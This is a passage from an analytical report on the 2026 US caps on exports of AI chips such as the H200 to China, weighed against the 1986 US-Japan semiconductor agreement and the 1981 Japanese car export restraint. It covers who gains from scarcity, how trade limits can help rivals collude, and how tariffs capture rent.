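A year earlier, in its last days, the Biden administration had tried a different way of rationing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) placed few limits on 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. It kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries, such as India and Poland, received fixed quotas of computing power:

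| Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| A country, for 2025 to 2027 together | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A country that had given the US government security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 100,000 |
| An approved data center company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| A single buyer using the exemption for small orders, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

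Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, likewise gives the basic country limit as 50,000 chips. BIS would presume approval up to that limit and deny applications above it. On CNAS's estimate, the 2026 formula would let China buy 17 times as many H200s as the basic quota allowed a country like India. However, the approved companies' chips did not count toward a country's quota, so its real total could be much higher.

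The Diffusion Rule also set percentage limits for companies from the United States and 18 listed allies that obtained a general approval to build data centers around the world. Such a company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside this group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of 200,000 H200s, it could have up to 100,000 abroad, including up to 50,000 outside the allied countries, with no more than 14,000 in any one non-allied country.

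These percentages applied to all the advanced AI chips a company owned, regardless of model, so a company that bought newer chips at home could also place more computing power abroad. The 2026 formula uses a separate base for each product, so a US customer who switches from the H200 to a newer chip adds nothing to the H200's ceiling. Under the older percentages, American and allied companies also kept ownership of the chips they placed abroad, whereas the 2026 rule allows sales to Chinese buyers.

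BIS never enforced the quotas. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a May 13, 2025 press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to decide whether the press release was a rule. Agencies have to submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them.

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations, and BIS wrote its January 2026 policy into a paragraph that the rule had revised. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only on November 19, 2026, in a new rule that also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

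### Bills in Congress

Some lawmakers have preferred to give American buyers priority. The best-known proposal is the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks. In its simplest form, a priority rule requires exporters to serve US customers first and lets them export whatever is left, with no set percentage. If a company makes 100,000 chips in a quarter and US customers want 90,000, it can export 10,000. It can export 60,000 if they want 40,000, and none if they want 120,000.

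Strong US demand reduces exports under a priority rule but raises the ceiling under the 50 percent formula. The January 2026 rule combines the two, because its certification on US supply acts as a priority rule. In a shortage, the certification should be the stricter limit, if BIS enforces it. Once US customers have switched to newer chips and H200s are plentiful, only the formula still restricts sales.

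*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to have the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defense bill. By October 2026, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three other export-control bills to that bill.

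The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. As of December 4, it was not law, and BIS was still reviewing H200 applications case by case. Faisal mentions no change to the 50 percent formula. If the act passes, Congress could block an H200 license even if it meets the formula and all of BIS's other conditions.

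## Three readings of the 1980s record

People who studied or took part in the 1986 agreement still disagree about whether it worked. Several economists argue that it backfired, while some former officials and the American chip industry argue that it got results where softer promises had failed. One can also accept much of either account but doubt that it applies to AI chips, because Washington wanted different things in 1986 and 2026.

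Much of the argument is about managed trade, in which governments agree on outcomes such as prices, quantities or market shares. The usual alternative is to agree on rules, such as removing a quota, and accept whatever sales follow. The 1986 agreement managed outcomes through price floors and the 20 percent figure for foreign sales in Japan, and one of these could have failed while the other worked.

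### The case that managed trade backfired

The economists Douglas Irwin, Richard Baldwin and Kenneth Flamm are among the agreement's critics. Irwin worked on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987. He argues that the price floors pushed MITI into organizing a shortage, which brought Japanese firms large profits at the expense of American computer makers. The American firms that had left the DRAM business did not return, while South Korean firms expanded.

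The American chip industry recovered after the mid-1980s, but Irwin thinks the agreement had little to do with it. In his view, American firms did well to leave memory chips, where Japanese and Korean producers were soon competing hard with each other, and to concentrate on microprocessors and custom chips. If he is right, bringing American firms back into DRAMs would have been a poor goal even if the price floors had achieved it.

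Irwin also makes a political argument, that the agreement turned an industry's complaint into the government's own concern. Once it existed, officials who had opposed it had to help enforce it, because the United States would lose credibility if Japan ignored it. Monitoring and renewal gave the SIA regular access to senior officials, and computer makers needed several years to organize against the agreement.

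Irwin supports this with a later case. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against South Korean DRAM makers. In January 1993 the Korean side offered a settlement, with monitoring of export prices and a promise of measurable growth in US chip sales in Korea. The Clinton administration said it wanted such agreements, but it did not pursue this one. Micron preferred duties, and no other American firm pressed for the deal. Micron gained little, because the final dumping margins were only 0.74 to 7.19 percent, down from preliminary margins as high as 87.40 percent. The case suggests that one firm's wishes can matter more than a government's stated trade policy.

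Flamm objects less to managing trade than to how Washington did it. His book *Mismanaged Trade* (1996) calls for new international ground rules for governments and firms in high-technology industries. His main argument, according to *Flawed Policy*, Jeffrey Hart's 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is that US law wrongly treated forward pricing as predatory dumping. Flamm argues that the resulting agreement gave MITI the chance to promote a cartel, which Japanese firms later continued on their own.

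Flamm wants dumping law to compare prices with marginal cost instead of average cost. The plant in the earlier example has fixed costs of $20 million a quarter and spends another $1 on each of its 10 million chips, so its average cost is $3. If the market price falls to $2, the firm loses $10 million by selling all its chips and $20 million by selling none. Flamm's test would allow those sales, because the price is above the marginal cost of $1. Hart points out, and Flamm acknowledges, that good data on marginal cost are very hard to find.

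In May 2026, the economist Simon Evenett applied seven criticisms of 1980s managed trade to a proposed US–China Board of Trade. The Board would not handle AI chips. The US request for comments on it concerned trade in "non-sensitive products", according to *Comments to USTR Regarding the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026), a submission from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

A criticism of the Board therefore applies to the chip cap only if it also holds for trade that a government restricts on security grounds. Economists commonly object, for example, that markets choose quantities better than officials do. *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* (Moore 2026), a Fox News column, makes this objection to chip export controls. This objection is weaker for AI chips than for ordinary goods, because a buyer and seller have little reason to consider the security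 risk that their deal creates for others. Irwin's point about lobbying applies just as strongly to AI chips, since Nvidia has as much reason to influence a chip quota as the SIA had to influence price floors.

### The case for numbers backed by sanctions

Clyde Prestowitz, the former Commerce official, thought American negotiators usually asked for too little. Irwin quotes his account of a typical exchange. The Americans ask for access to the Japanese market, and the Japanese reply that they already have it. The Americans complain that they never sell anything. When the Japanese ask how much they want to sell, the Americans cannot answer, because naming a market share would contradict their free-market principles.

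With a number in an agreement, a government can tell whether the other side has kept its promise. In 1983 MITI had agreed to encourage Japanese firms to buy American chips, and Irwin finds that the published wording of the 1986 agreement differed little from this. What was new was the 20 percent figure in the secret side letter and the US readiness to punish Japan for missing its commitments. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 8.5 percent just before the agreement to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992.

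Irwin disputes Prestowitz's claim that US negotiators could never ask for 20 percent. Trade Representative Clayton Yeutter did so in Tokyo on May 28, 1986. The side letter was vague. It recorded the American industry's "expectation" of a share slightly above 20 percent, and Japan's view that "this can be realized". Because the promise was so loose, the case for the agreement depends heavily on the tariffs. Irwin himself writes that they persuaded Japanese firms to follow MITI's directives more closely.

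US officials argued that the threat of retaliation had made Japan accept the market-share terms. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Strategy Toward Trade With Japan That Will Work* gives the tariffs less credit, arguing that American firms, frustrated with years of failed government efforts, negotiated their own way into the Japanese market. The two explanations are hard to separate because a Japanese company worried about tariffs would have been more willing to negotiate with an American supplier.

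Laura Tyson, an economist who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, defended what she called "cautious activism" in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992). She wanted the United States to bargain hard for access to foreign markets and to press other governments to enforce their antitrust laws. Hart thinks Flamm's evidence vindicates important parts of her argument. Flamm found that American sales in Japan had grown across all types of chip, and rising demand for American specialties such as microprocessors does not easily explain such broad growth.

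Tyson's book also examines evidence of collusion among Japanese exporters. A defender of the market-share target can therefore accept that the price floors did harm. Tyson and Flamm disagree about less than the titles of their books suggest.

The SIA also defended the price floors. Tech Monitor, a technology news outlet that disliked the agreement, printed the association's case in full around 1988. The SIA said American memory makers had lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese competitors a reported $4 billion. It argued that US law required action against dumping and that the obvious alternative was duties of up to 188 percent. It said it had challenged every critic to suggest something better and that none had succeeded.

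By then DRAMs were scarce, and the SIA denied that the agreement was to blame. It argued that the price floors had no effect while market prices were above them, and that ending the agreement would not produce more chips. It traced the shortage to the slump, when chipmakers were losing money and built the plants then in use. The SIA was right that such floors do nothing by themselves, but MITI had cut production to enforce the agreement, and Irwin thinks those cuts also reduced later investment in capacity.

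The SIA's position on the market-share target changed. In 1990 it called 20 percent a threshold after which market forces would take over. When the foreign share passed that level, a spokesman for Texas Instruments said the industry would be happier with less government involvement. The SIA quickly denied that it wanted to drop targets, and some industry sources suggested a higher target.

Prestowitz was still defending the agreement in December 2021, when he replied in the *Wall Street Journal* to Chad Bown's article "The False Allure of Managed Trade". *After the WTO*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, now applies a broader version of the case to China, arguing that governments have to manage trade with state-directed economies because such countries are not purely commercial partners. This argument supports negotiating with Beijing, which the 2026 chip rule does not require.

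### The case that the precedent applies only in part

Unlike the 1986 agreement, which restrained an ally's exports to protect American producers, the 2026 caps restrain American firms' own exports to keep a lead over a rival and protect American buyers.

Security played some part in the earlier dispute. The US military feared depending on imports for key chips, according to Tech Monitor. But officials mostly spoke of industrial strength. Physics Today quoted Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige calling semiconductors "the building blocks of high technology". The 2026 rule has more in common with the measures Bown described in 2020, which restricted exports from specialized American suppliers to constrain the Chinese company Huawei.

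| | 1986 agreement | 2026 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Whose exports | Japanese firms' | American firms' |
| Who restrains them | MITI, under US pressure | BIS |
| Main US aims | Protect American chipmakers and increase their sales in Japan | Keep a lead over China in AI and keep American buyers supplied |
| What the percentage means | A foreign share of Japan's market that both sides expected | The most that exporters may sell, relative to US sales |
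| Who pays if scarcity raises the export price | American and other foreign buyers | Chinese buyers |

The last row changes how Washington should count the costs. In the hypothetical market described earlier, an export limit cost buyers $320 million in higher prices and $40 million in lost value from chips they no longer bought. If the buyers are American and the sellers Japanese, the United States bears the full $360 million, apart from whatever its own chipmakers gain. If the buyers are Chinese and the sellers American, the United States receives the $320 million and China bears the $40 million loss. A government trying to slow China's progress might welcome both results.

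Other criticisms of the 1986 agreement are more serious when applied to today's caps on AI chip exports. When Korean firms entered the DRAM market, American computer makers gained new suppliers. But if scarcity helps Chinese firms develop competitive AI chips, the caps will have weakened the American lead they were meant to protect.

The administration's aims also conflict. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argues that controlled sales strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That is a reason to sell many chips to China, but the aim of keeping a lead in computing power is a reason to sell few. High prices in China help keep that lead but hurt the American ecosystem, because they encourage buyers to look for Chinese alternatives.

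In *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, doubts that sales create lasting dependence. It argues that Beijing permits purchases as a reversible measure to relieve its leading AI firms while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Beijing's behavior fits this account. In January 2026, CNAS described reports that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told companies to buy them only when necessary. A government that can allow or restrict purchases in this way is unlikely to become dependent on them by accident.

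### The dispute over the 50 percent cap

Kessler defended the policy before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026. Quaggin reported that he called the number of chips shipped "trivial". According to FDD, he said BIS had screened buyers, refused some orders and required buyers to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", a few days after the administration moved to block Chinese companies' remote access to the newest chips.

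License figures partly support this defense. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, reported that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies. As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having approvals.

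Low shipments do not show that the cap is at the right level, however. Beijing's discouragement and Nvidia's decision can both hold down sales, and either could change. The number of approvals is also close to CNAS's estimate of the ceiling, equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. That may be a coincidence, since CNAS's figure is rough and some approvals may cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But if companies used all these approvals for shipments to China, exports would approach the level CNAS considers too high.

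CNAS put the ceiling only slightly below OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025, and considered that enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time. This comparison will soon be out of date as American computing power grows. Comparing the ceiling with China's own production gives better evidence of what China would gain. CNAS estimated that production at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for 2026, but warns that the actual figure could be much higher.

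CNAS also expects the rule's limits on who may use the chips to fail. The limits rely on Chinese companies such as Alibaba to screen and report their own customers, even when the Communist Party doesn't want them to. About 31 percent of the chips BIS approved (272,000) were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. If BIS cannot control who uses the chips inside China, the total number of chips and the level of the cap matter more.

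FDD instead objects that even small sales help China's military and its AI companies. Only a ceiling close to zero would address that. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, likewise told Congress that selling H200s was a "wrong path", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

The administration can reply that BIS still reviews every application and can refuse sales below the ceiling, but that safeguard depends on how carefully BIS conducts the reviews. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some approvals went ahead over other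 agencies' objections. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused President Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

The formula gives little reason for choosing 50 percent. Past US sales of a chip reflect American demand, which has no fixed relation to how much computing power China could safely have. Computer makers had a similar complaint about the 20 percent figure for Japan, which one of their trade groups called "arbitrary at its inception in 1986". An arbitrary number can still be useful if it is easy to check, as Prestowitz argued. But its level needs some other justification.

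### Five questions of fact

Evidence from the 1980s can help settle some of these disagreements. It bears on five questions:

1. Who gained when chips became scarce? Irwin and Flamm say that Japanese producers profited at American computer makers' expense, while the SIA blamed the earlier slump for the shortage.
2. How did firms evade the rules, and did enforcement stop them? Defenders of the agreement credit the 1987 tariffs with changing Japanese behavior. CNAS doubts that BIS can enforce its conditions inside China.
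3. Did the limits bring in new competitors, or would those firms have entered anyway?
4. Did the foreign share of Japan's market rise because of the 20 percent figure, the threat of sanctions, or the efforts of American firms?
5. How did other governments, courts and chip buyers change the rules? If they could undo much of the 1986 agreement within five years, the 2026 formula may not last long either.

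## Who gained when chips became scarce

Memory prices rose twice after the 1986 agreement. The first rise nearly doubled the US price of a 256K DRAM by late September 1986 and ended when the Commerce Department lowered its price floors. The second was slower, lasted longer, and took prices above the floors. Irwin puts the price at about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988.

The 59 percent increase was larger than it looks, because DRAM prices normally fall. According to Flamm's *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (1993), a twenty-year decline ended abruptly in 1987, and prices then had the first large and lasting increase in the industry's recorded history. If the price had instead dropped by 20 percent a year, a slow decline for a DRAM, the chip would have cost about $1.40 at the end of 1988, which is $2.10 less than buyers paid.

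The price a company paid depended heavily on how it bought its chips. Flamm reports an industry estimate that in early 1989 chipmakers sold about 70 percent of DRAMs directly to large electronics companies under contract, while authorized distributors sold 15 percent, mostly to smaller customers. The other 15 percent went through the spot market, where brokers and speculators traded chips for immediate delivery. Between early 1987 and early 1988, US contract prices for 256K DRAMs rose by 60 percent, while spot prices quadrupled at the large retail vendor whose advertised prices Flamm tracked weekly. If spot purchases started at 15 percent of spending, and distributors' prices moved with contract prices, the average price roughly doubled (0.85 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.96).

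Most contracts were informal. Chipmakers generally treated the agreed price as a maximum, although they canceled or reduced some customers' orders during the shortage. To get a volume discount, large buyers sometimes ordered more chips than they needed and sold the rest to brokers. Spot prices were far above contract prices, so an American computer maker that resold chips this way would have received part of the profit from scarcity.

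### Output cuts and computer demand

Computer makers were expanding quickly again in 1987 and 1988, while MITI's guidance had held back Japanese output and then investment in new plants. Irwin attributes the rise in chip prices to both but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The earlier hypothetical market shows why it is difficult to tell how much of a price increase the restraint caused. Buyers want 100 million chips at $10, and 5 million fewer for each extra dollar. Suppose they come to want 20 million more at every price, while output falls from 100 million to 90 million. The price rises to $16. Had output stayed at 100 million, the price would have risen to $14, so the growth in demand seems to explain $4 of the increase and the output cut $2. But if, without the restraint, chipmakers would have built enough plants to supply 120 million chips at $10, the price would not have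 risen, and the restraint explains the whole $6.

The answer therefore depends on how many plants Japanese firms would have built without the agreement, and the SIA and Irwin disagree about that. Both the slump and the output cuts could have discouraged investment.

Regional price differences give some evidence of the agreement's effect. Growing demand for computers should have raised DRAM prices in Japan as well as abroad, but Irwin reports that long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed. Flamm found that regional differences had been unimportant until 1985. After the agreement, prices inside Japan dropped below export prices, and in 1988 the Japanese business press described the gap as large. MITI also gave exporters informal guidelines on how much to supply to each region, to keep them from diverting chips between markets.

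In an open market, traders would have bought chips in Japan and sold them in the United States until prices were nearly equal. The price gaps are therefore good evidence that export controls kept American prices up, but they don't reliably measure the size of the effect because the price series are not exactly comparable. The regional survey by Dataquest, a market research firm, recorded contract prices in most countries but wholesale prices in Japan.

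EPROMs had the same kind of price floors as DRAMs, but Irwin finds no similar jump in their price. Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments had all continued to make EPROMs, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market than of the DRAM market, where they had 80 to 90 percent of world sales.

The effect of a production cut depends on the market share of the firms making it. If firms with 85 percent of a market cut output by 10 percent, total supply falls by 8.5 percent, and their competitors would have to produce 57 percent more to replace it. If the firms making the cut have only 40 percent of the market, their competitors need to produce only about 7 percent more. Any attempt to make EPROMs scarce would have sent customers to Intel.

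This comparison is imperfect because demand for EPROMs may have grown more slowly than demand for DRAMs, but it suggests that price floors alone did not cause the surge. Japanese firms could raise DRAM prices so far because buyers had few other suppliers.

### Estimates of gains and losses

Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs in 1988 alone, a figure Irwin takes from Flamm's earlier work. This total includes what they would have earned without the agreement and leaves out profit on the 256K chip.

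That profit also followed reported losses of $4 billion in 1985 and 1986, more than three times as much. Chipmakers need good years to pay for bad ones, so high profits in 1988 do not prove there was a cartel. But those profits gave Japanese firms money for research and new plants, so a policy meant to relieve American chipmakers helped finance their strongest competitors.

Hufbauer and Elliott, in *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States*, tried to isolate the effect of the restraint. Irwin, who calls their figures for chips back-of-the-envelope calculations, reports the first three amounts below:

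| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| American chip buyers | Lose $1.2 billion |
| Foreign chipmakers | Gain $835 million |
| American chipmakers | Gain $260 million |
| Value of purchases that buyers gave up | About $140 million lost |

The buyers' loss happens to match the Japanese profit on 1M chips, but the two numbers measure different things.

Jim Whitney lists inputs that fit these results in a table for an economics course. American buyers imported $4.185 billion of the chips, and the restraint raised import prices by as much as a 25 percent tariff would have. At that rate, a $1 chip would cost $1.25, and the extra 25 cents is one-fifth of the new price. One-fifth of $4.185 billion is $837 million, almost exactly the foreign chipmakers' gain.

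The estimate therefore depends on the 25 percent figure. With the same value of imports, a 10 percent price increase would mean a foreign gain of about $380 million, and a 50 percent increase about $1.4 billion. Whitney's table dates the case to 1989, when the worst of the shortage may already have passed.

The estimate of American producers' gain may be too low. Whitney gives imports a 55 percent share. If that refers to the same market, American firms sold about $3.4 billion of these chips, and a gain of $260 million implies that their prices rose by only about 8 percent. That seems small, because DRAMs were nearly identical whoever made them. If the prices of American chips had also risen by 25 percent, their makers would have gained almost $700 million, and American buyers would have paid the difference.

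According to the published figures, the chip agreement cost the United States a net $974 million, 86 percent of which went to foreign chipmakers. Hufbauer and Elliott estimate that foreign producers captured perhaps 70 percent of the net loss from all US import protection in 1990. The agreement was therefore an expensive form of protection even by the standards of the time.

Among American chipmakers, Texas Instruments and Micron gained most because they still sold DRAMs. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profit in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Micron's profit was 23.8 percent of its revenue in 1989, compared with 9 percent at IBM. Investors had expected some benefit for the wider industry. Irwin cites research by Hughes, Lenway and Rayburn that found unusually high stock returns for American merchant chipmakers on several days when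 news of the agreement came out.

American workers gained little. Hufbauer and Elliott estimated that the restraint added 2,300 jobs at chipmakers, at a cost to buyers of $526,000 per job. A rough calculation by the economist Arthur Denzau suggests that computer makers cut one job for every job saved in DRAMs, which would mean no net gain in American jobs.

Flamm's later book also covers costs outside the United States. According to Jeffrey Hart's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Flamm concluded that Japanese chipmakers' gains were much smaller than the losses of equipment makers and their customers, some of whom were Japanese.

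### How trade limits can help rivals collude

Some economists believe that Japanese firms learned from the agreement to stop competing hard with one another, so its effects went beyond a few years of higher prices. Baldwin (1990) argues in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the price floor forced firms to reduce capacity, which raised world prices and turned the market into a cartel.

The argument depends on the low marginal cost of chips. Suppose five firms can each make 20 million chips at a marginal cost of $2, and together they sell all 100 million at $10. A price floor of $14 reduces sales to 80 million and leaves each firm with a fifth of its capacity idle. Every firm is then tempted to undercut the others secretly, because each extra chip sold at just under $14 earns almost $12 above its marginal cost.

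The floor becomes much easier to maintain if the firms let their capacity shrink to 80 million chips. They can then sell everything they make at $14, and none of them has spare chips to offer at a discount. Even if the government abolished the floor, the price would stay at $14 until someone built a new plant.

Baldwin objects to the price floor but not to the whole agreement. He thinks Japanese firms were probably not pricing to drive out rivals, so the floor suppressed ordinary competition. But he thinks the Japanese market was probably closed, seriously harming foreign chipmakers, and he regards that as anticompetitive too.

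A limit on exports can also weaken competition without reducing supply. Irwin calls this a "facilitating practice", a term from the economist Kala Krishna. Suppose an American and a Japanese firm each sell 50 million chips at $10, and each chip costs $8 to make. Without a limit, if the American firm raises its price to $11, most of its customers switch to the Japanese firm. The American firm might keep 10 million sales, and its profit would fall from $100 million to $30 million.

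Now suppose Japan limits its firm to 50 million chips, the number it already sells. The American firm raises its price to $11 again, but its customers can't switch because the Japanese firm has no more chips to offer. If 5 million of them stop buying, the American firm sells 45 million chips and makes a profit of $135 million. The Japanese firm has more customers than it can serve at $10, so it raises its price too. Both firms gain without having to discuss prices with each other.

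The same reasoning could apply among the Japanese firms. NEC could raise its price more safely if it knew that Hitachi and Toshiba were following MITI's guidance and would not expand.

In economic theory, export limits might also make collusion harder. Members of a cartel stay in line partly because cheating could start a price war, but a firm with an export limit can't flood a foreign market to punish a cheater. This probably mattered less in the DRAM case, because firms did not need to threaten a price war when MITI could discipline uncooperative ones by delaying their export licenses.

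According to Flamm, whom Irwin quotes, before 1986 Japanese producers seem to have coordinated restraint successfully only after politicians and officials had responded to trade friction. Flamm's view is that the firms later kept a cartel going by themselves. This is consistent with US DRAM prices staying well above the estimated price floors even though MITI intervened less from 1989.

The evidence for a private cartel is weaker than the evidence for MITI's role. Baldwin argues that prices could have stayed high after 1989 simply because firms had built too few plants earlier. American companies also complained that Japanese suppliers were refusing to sell them enough chips, and hinted that the motive was revenge. Irwin thinks the suppliers more likely served their long-standing customers first.

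Flamm's account of how companies bought DRAMs supports Irwin on this point. By one industry estimate, just testing and approving a second supplier for a chip already in use cost $120,000, so computer makers preferred to have only a few suppliers. They made informal long-term contracts mainly to be sure of getting chips, and in a shortage many cared more about supply than about price. An American company that had shopped around for the cheapest chips in 1985 could expect suppliers to serve it last in 1988, whether or not they were colluding.

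### The 1981 limit on Japanese cars

Japan had restrained exports to the United States before. In 1981, at the Reagan administration's request, it agreed to ship no more than 1.68 million cars a year, a limit it raised to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes studied the effects in a 1999 article, parts of which appear in Rysman (2009), in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*.

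Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes used 2,217 observations of car models sold between 1971 and 1990 to estimate how buyers weighed price against features such as size, power and fuel cost. From this they worked out the price at which each manufacturer would earn the most, given its costs. They then estimated how large a tax on each Japanese car would have led to the prices buyers actually paid. A tax of zero would mean the restraint had not raised Japanese prices.

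| Year | Estimated implicit tax per car | Standard error | Japanese shipments compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | –$85 | $187 | 813 above |
| 1983 | $1 | $248 | 19,194 above |
| 1985 | $361 | $303 | 99,407 above |
| 1987 | $1,558 | $353 | 128,617 below |
| 1990 | $1,063 | $469 | 594,172 below |

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. From 1981 to 1983, the restraint on Japanese car exports had almost no measurable effect on prices, although Japan shipped about as many cars as the limit allowed.

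The article suggests that Japanese firms might not have sold many more cars without the quota, because high interest rates and a recession had reduced demand. MITI also divided the total among manufacturers partly by existing market share, which gave each company a reason to use its whole allocation in a weak year to keep it for better ones. Exporters can therefore fill a quota even when it produces no rent.

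The results for later years are harder to explain, because the estimated tax was highest from 1987 to 1990, when shipments were below the limit. Manufacturers may have learned to hold back shipments, as in the cartel argument about DRAMs, or the estimates may reflect some other cause of higher Japanese prices in those years.

In Rysman's summary, car buyers lost about $13 billion over the whole period and manufacturers gained about $10 billion in profit, a net loss of $3 billion. The standard error of the net loss is $7.5 billion, so the restraint could have caused a much larger loss or a net gain. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes estimate that the United States lost $11.2 billion in revenue by not using a tariff. That is several times the estimated net loss, which suggests that the choice between a tariff and an export restraint mattered more than whether to limit imports at all.

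### Who collects the rent on AI chips

The US government does collect a charge on the AI chip trade. Shortly after BIS issued the January 2026 rule, President Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on H200s, MI325Xs and similar chips that companies import into the United States and then re-export. According to Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, he used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Chips that stay in the country to expand American computing capacity are exempt, so US data centers do not pay the tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

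The administration had tried something similar in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China, as described in Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). That deal charged the companies for permission to export, whereas the 2026 policy combines a charge with a limit on quantity.

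How much of the rent each charge would capture depends on prices. In an example with invented prices, Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted at $20,000 each without a cap. The cap makes the chips scarce and raises the price to $28,000, which creates a rent of $8,000 per chip.

| Charge | Government receives | Rent left for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8,000 |
| 15 percent of the sale price | $4,200 | $3,800 |
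| 25 percent tariff on a chip valued at $12,000 when it enters the United States | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 25 percent tariff on a chip valued at $28,000 when it enters the United States | $7,000 | $1,000 |

The chip's value at the US border could be lower than its final price in China, for example if Nvidia imports it from its manufacturer before selling it. A 25 percent tariff could therefore bring in less than a 15 percent share of revenue.

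When the cap limits sales, Nvidia can't pass the tariff on to its customers, because they are already paying $28,000, the highest price at which they will buy all the available chips. The tariff therefore comes out of the rent. If Chinese companies want fewer chips than the cap allows, there is no rent, and the tariff is an ordinary cost. Nvidia then has to accept a smaller profit, raise its price and sell less, or do some of each.

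Chatham House objected that the 15 percent levy could make American companies less profitable and so less able to compete. This objection is strongest when no binding cap limits sales. Under a binding cap, the levy can take the extra profit Nvidia earns only because the government made its chips scarce, which would leave each sale at least as profitable as it was before the cap.

So few H200s reached China in 2026 that the cap seems to have created little profit from scarcity, and the tariff cannot have raised much money.

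Nvidia and AMD asked to sell Chinese-linked companies almost four times as many chips as CNAS estimated the cap would allow. This might mean the cap would create a large rent if Beijing let companies buy freely. But sellers may have applied for more licenses than they expected to use, much as Japanese carmakers filled their quotas to protect future allocations.

Buyers who can get scarce chips below the market price could profit, as well as Nvidia and the US government. In 1987 and 1988, DRAM buyers with contracts paid far less than companies that depended on the spot market. If Nvidia sold H200s to approved Chinese customers for $22,000 while others would pay $28,000, those customers would gain $6,000 per chip from the scarcity. A cloud company could collect that gain by charging more for computing time, without reselling any hardware. Beijing could direct the profit to companies it favors,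 because it can decide which Chinese companies may buy the chips.

Chinese chipmakers could gain as well. Texas Instruments and Micron earned more in 1988 because their Japanese competitors held back supply. Similarly, Huawei can charge more for its AI chips if Nvidia is not allowed to sell more of its own.

Collecting the rent also gives the US government a financial interest in exports that it limits for security reasons. At the invented prices, 850,000 H200s would bring in $2.6 billion to $6 billion in tariffs, depending on how customs officials valued them. Chatham House warned after the H20 deal that other companies might try to pay their way out of export controls. A fixed charge on every chip increases the temptation to relax those controls, because the government can raise more money by approving more sales, at least until the extra supply lowers the price.

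## How the rules were evaded and enforced

Scarcity made chips expensive, which rewarded anyone who could get around the rules that caused it. After 1986 companies did this in three ways. Some reportedly smuggled chips, which was illegal. Others arranged their business so that the price floors no longer covered it, which was legal. Others ignored MITI's requests, which was generally legal too because MITI's guidance did not bind them. The evidence is much better for some of these responses than for others:

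| Response | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap sales in third countries | Refusal to cooperate | Strong: regional price gaps and Japan's own account of brokers |
| Smuggling from Canada and Mexico | Illegal evasion | Anecdotes only |
| Assembling Toshiba chips in Malaysia | Lawful avoidance | Good: a dated deal between named companies |
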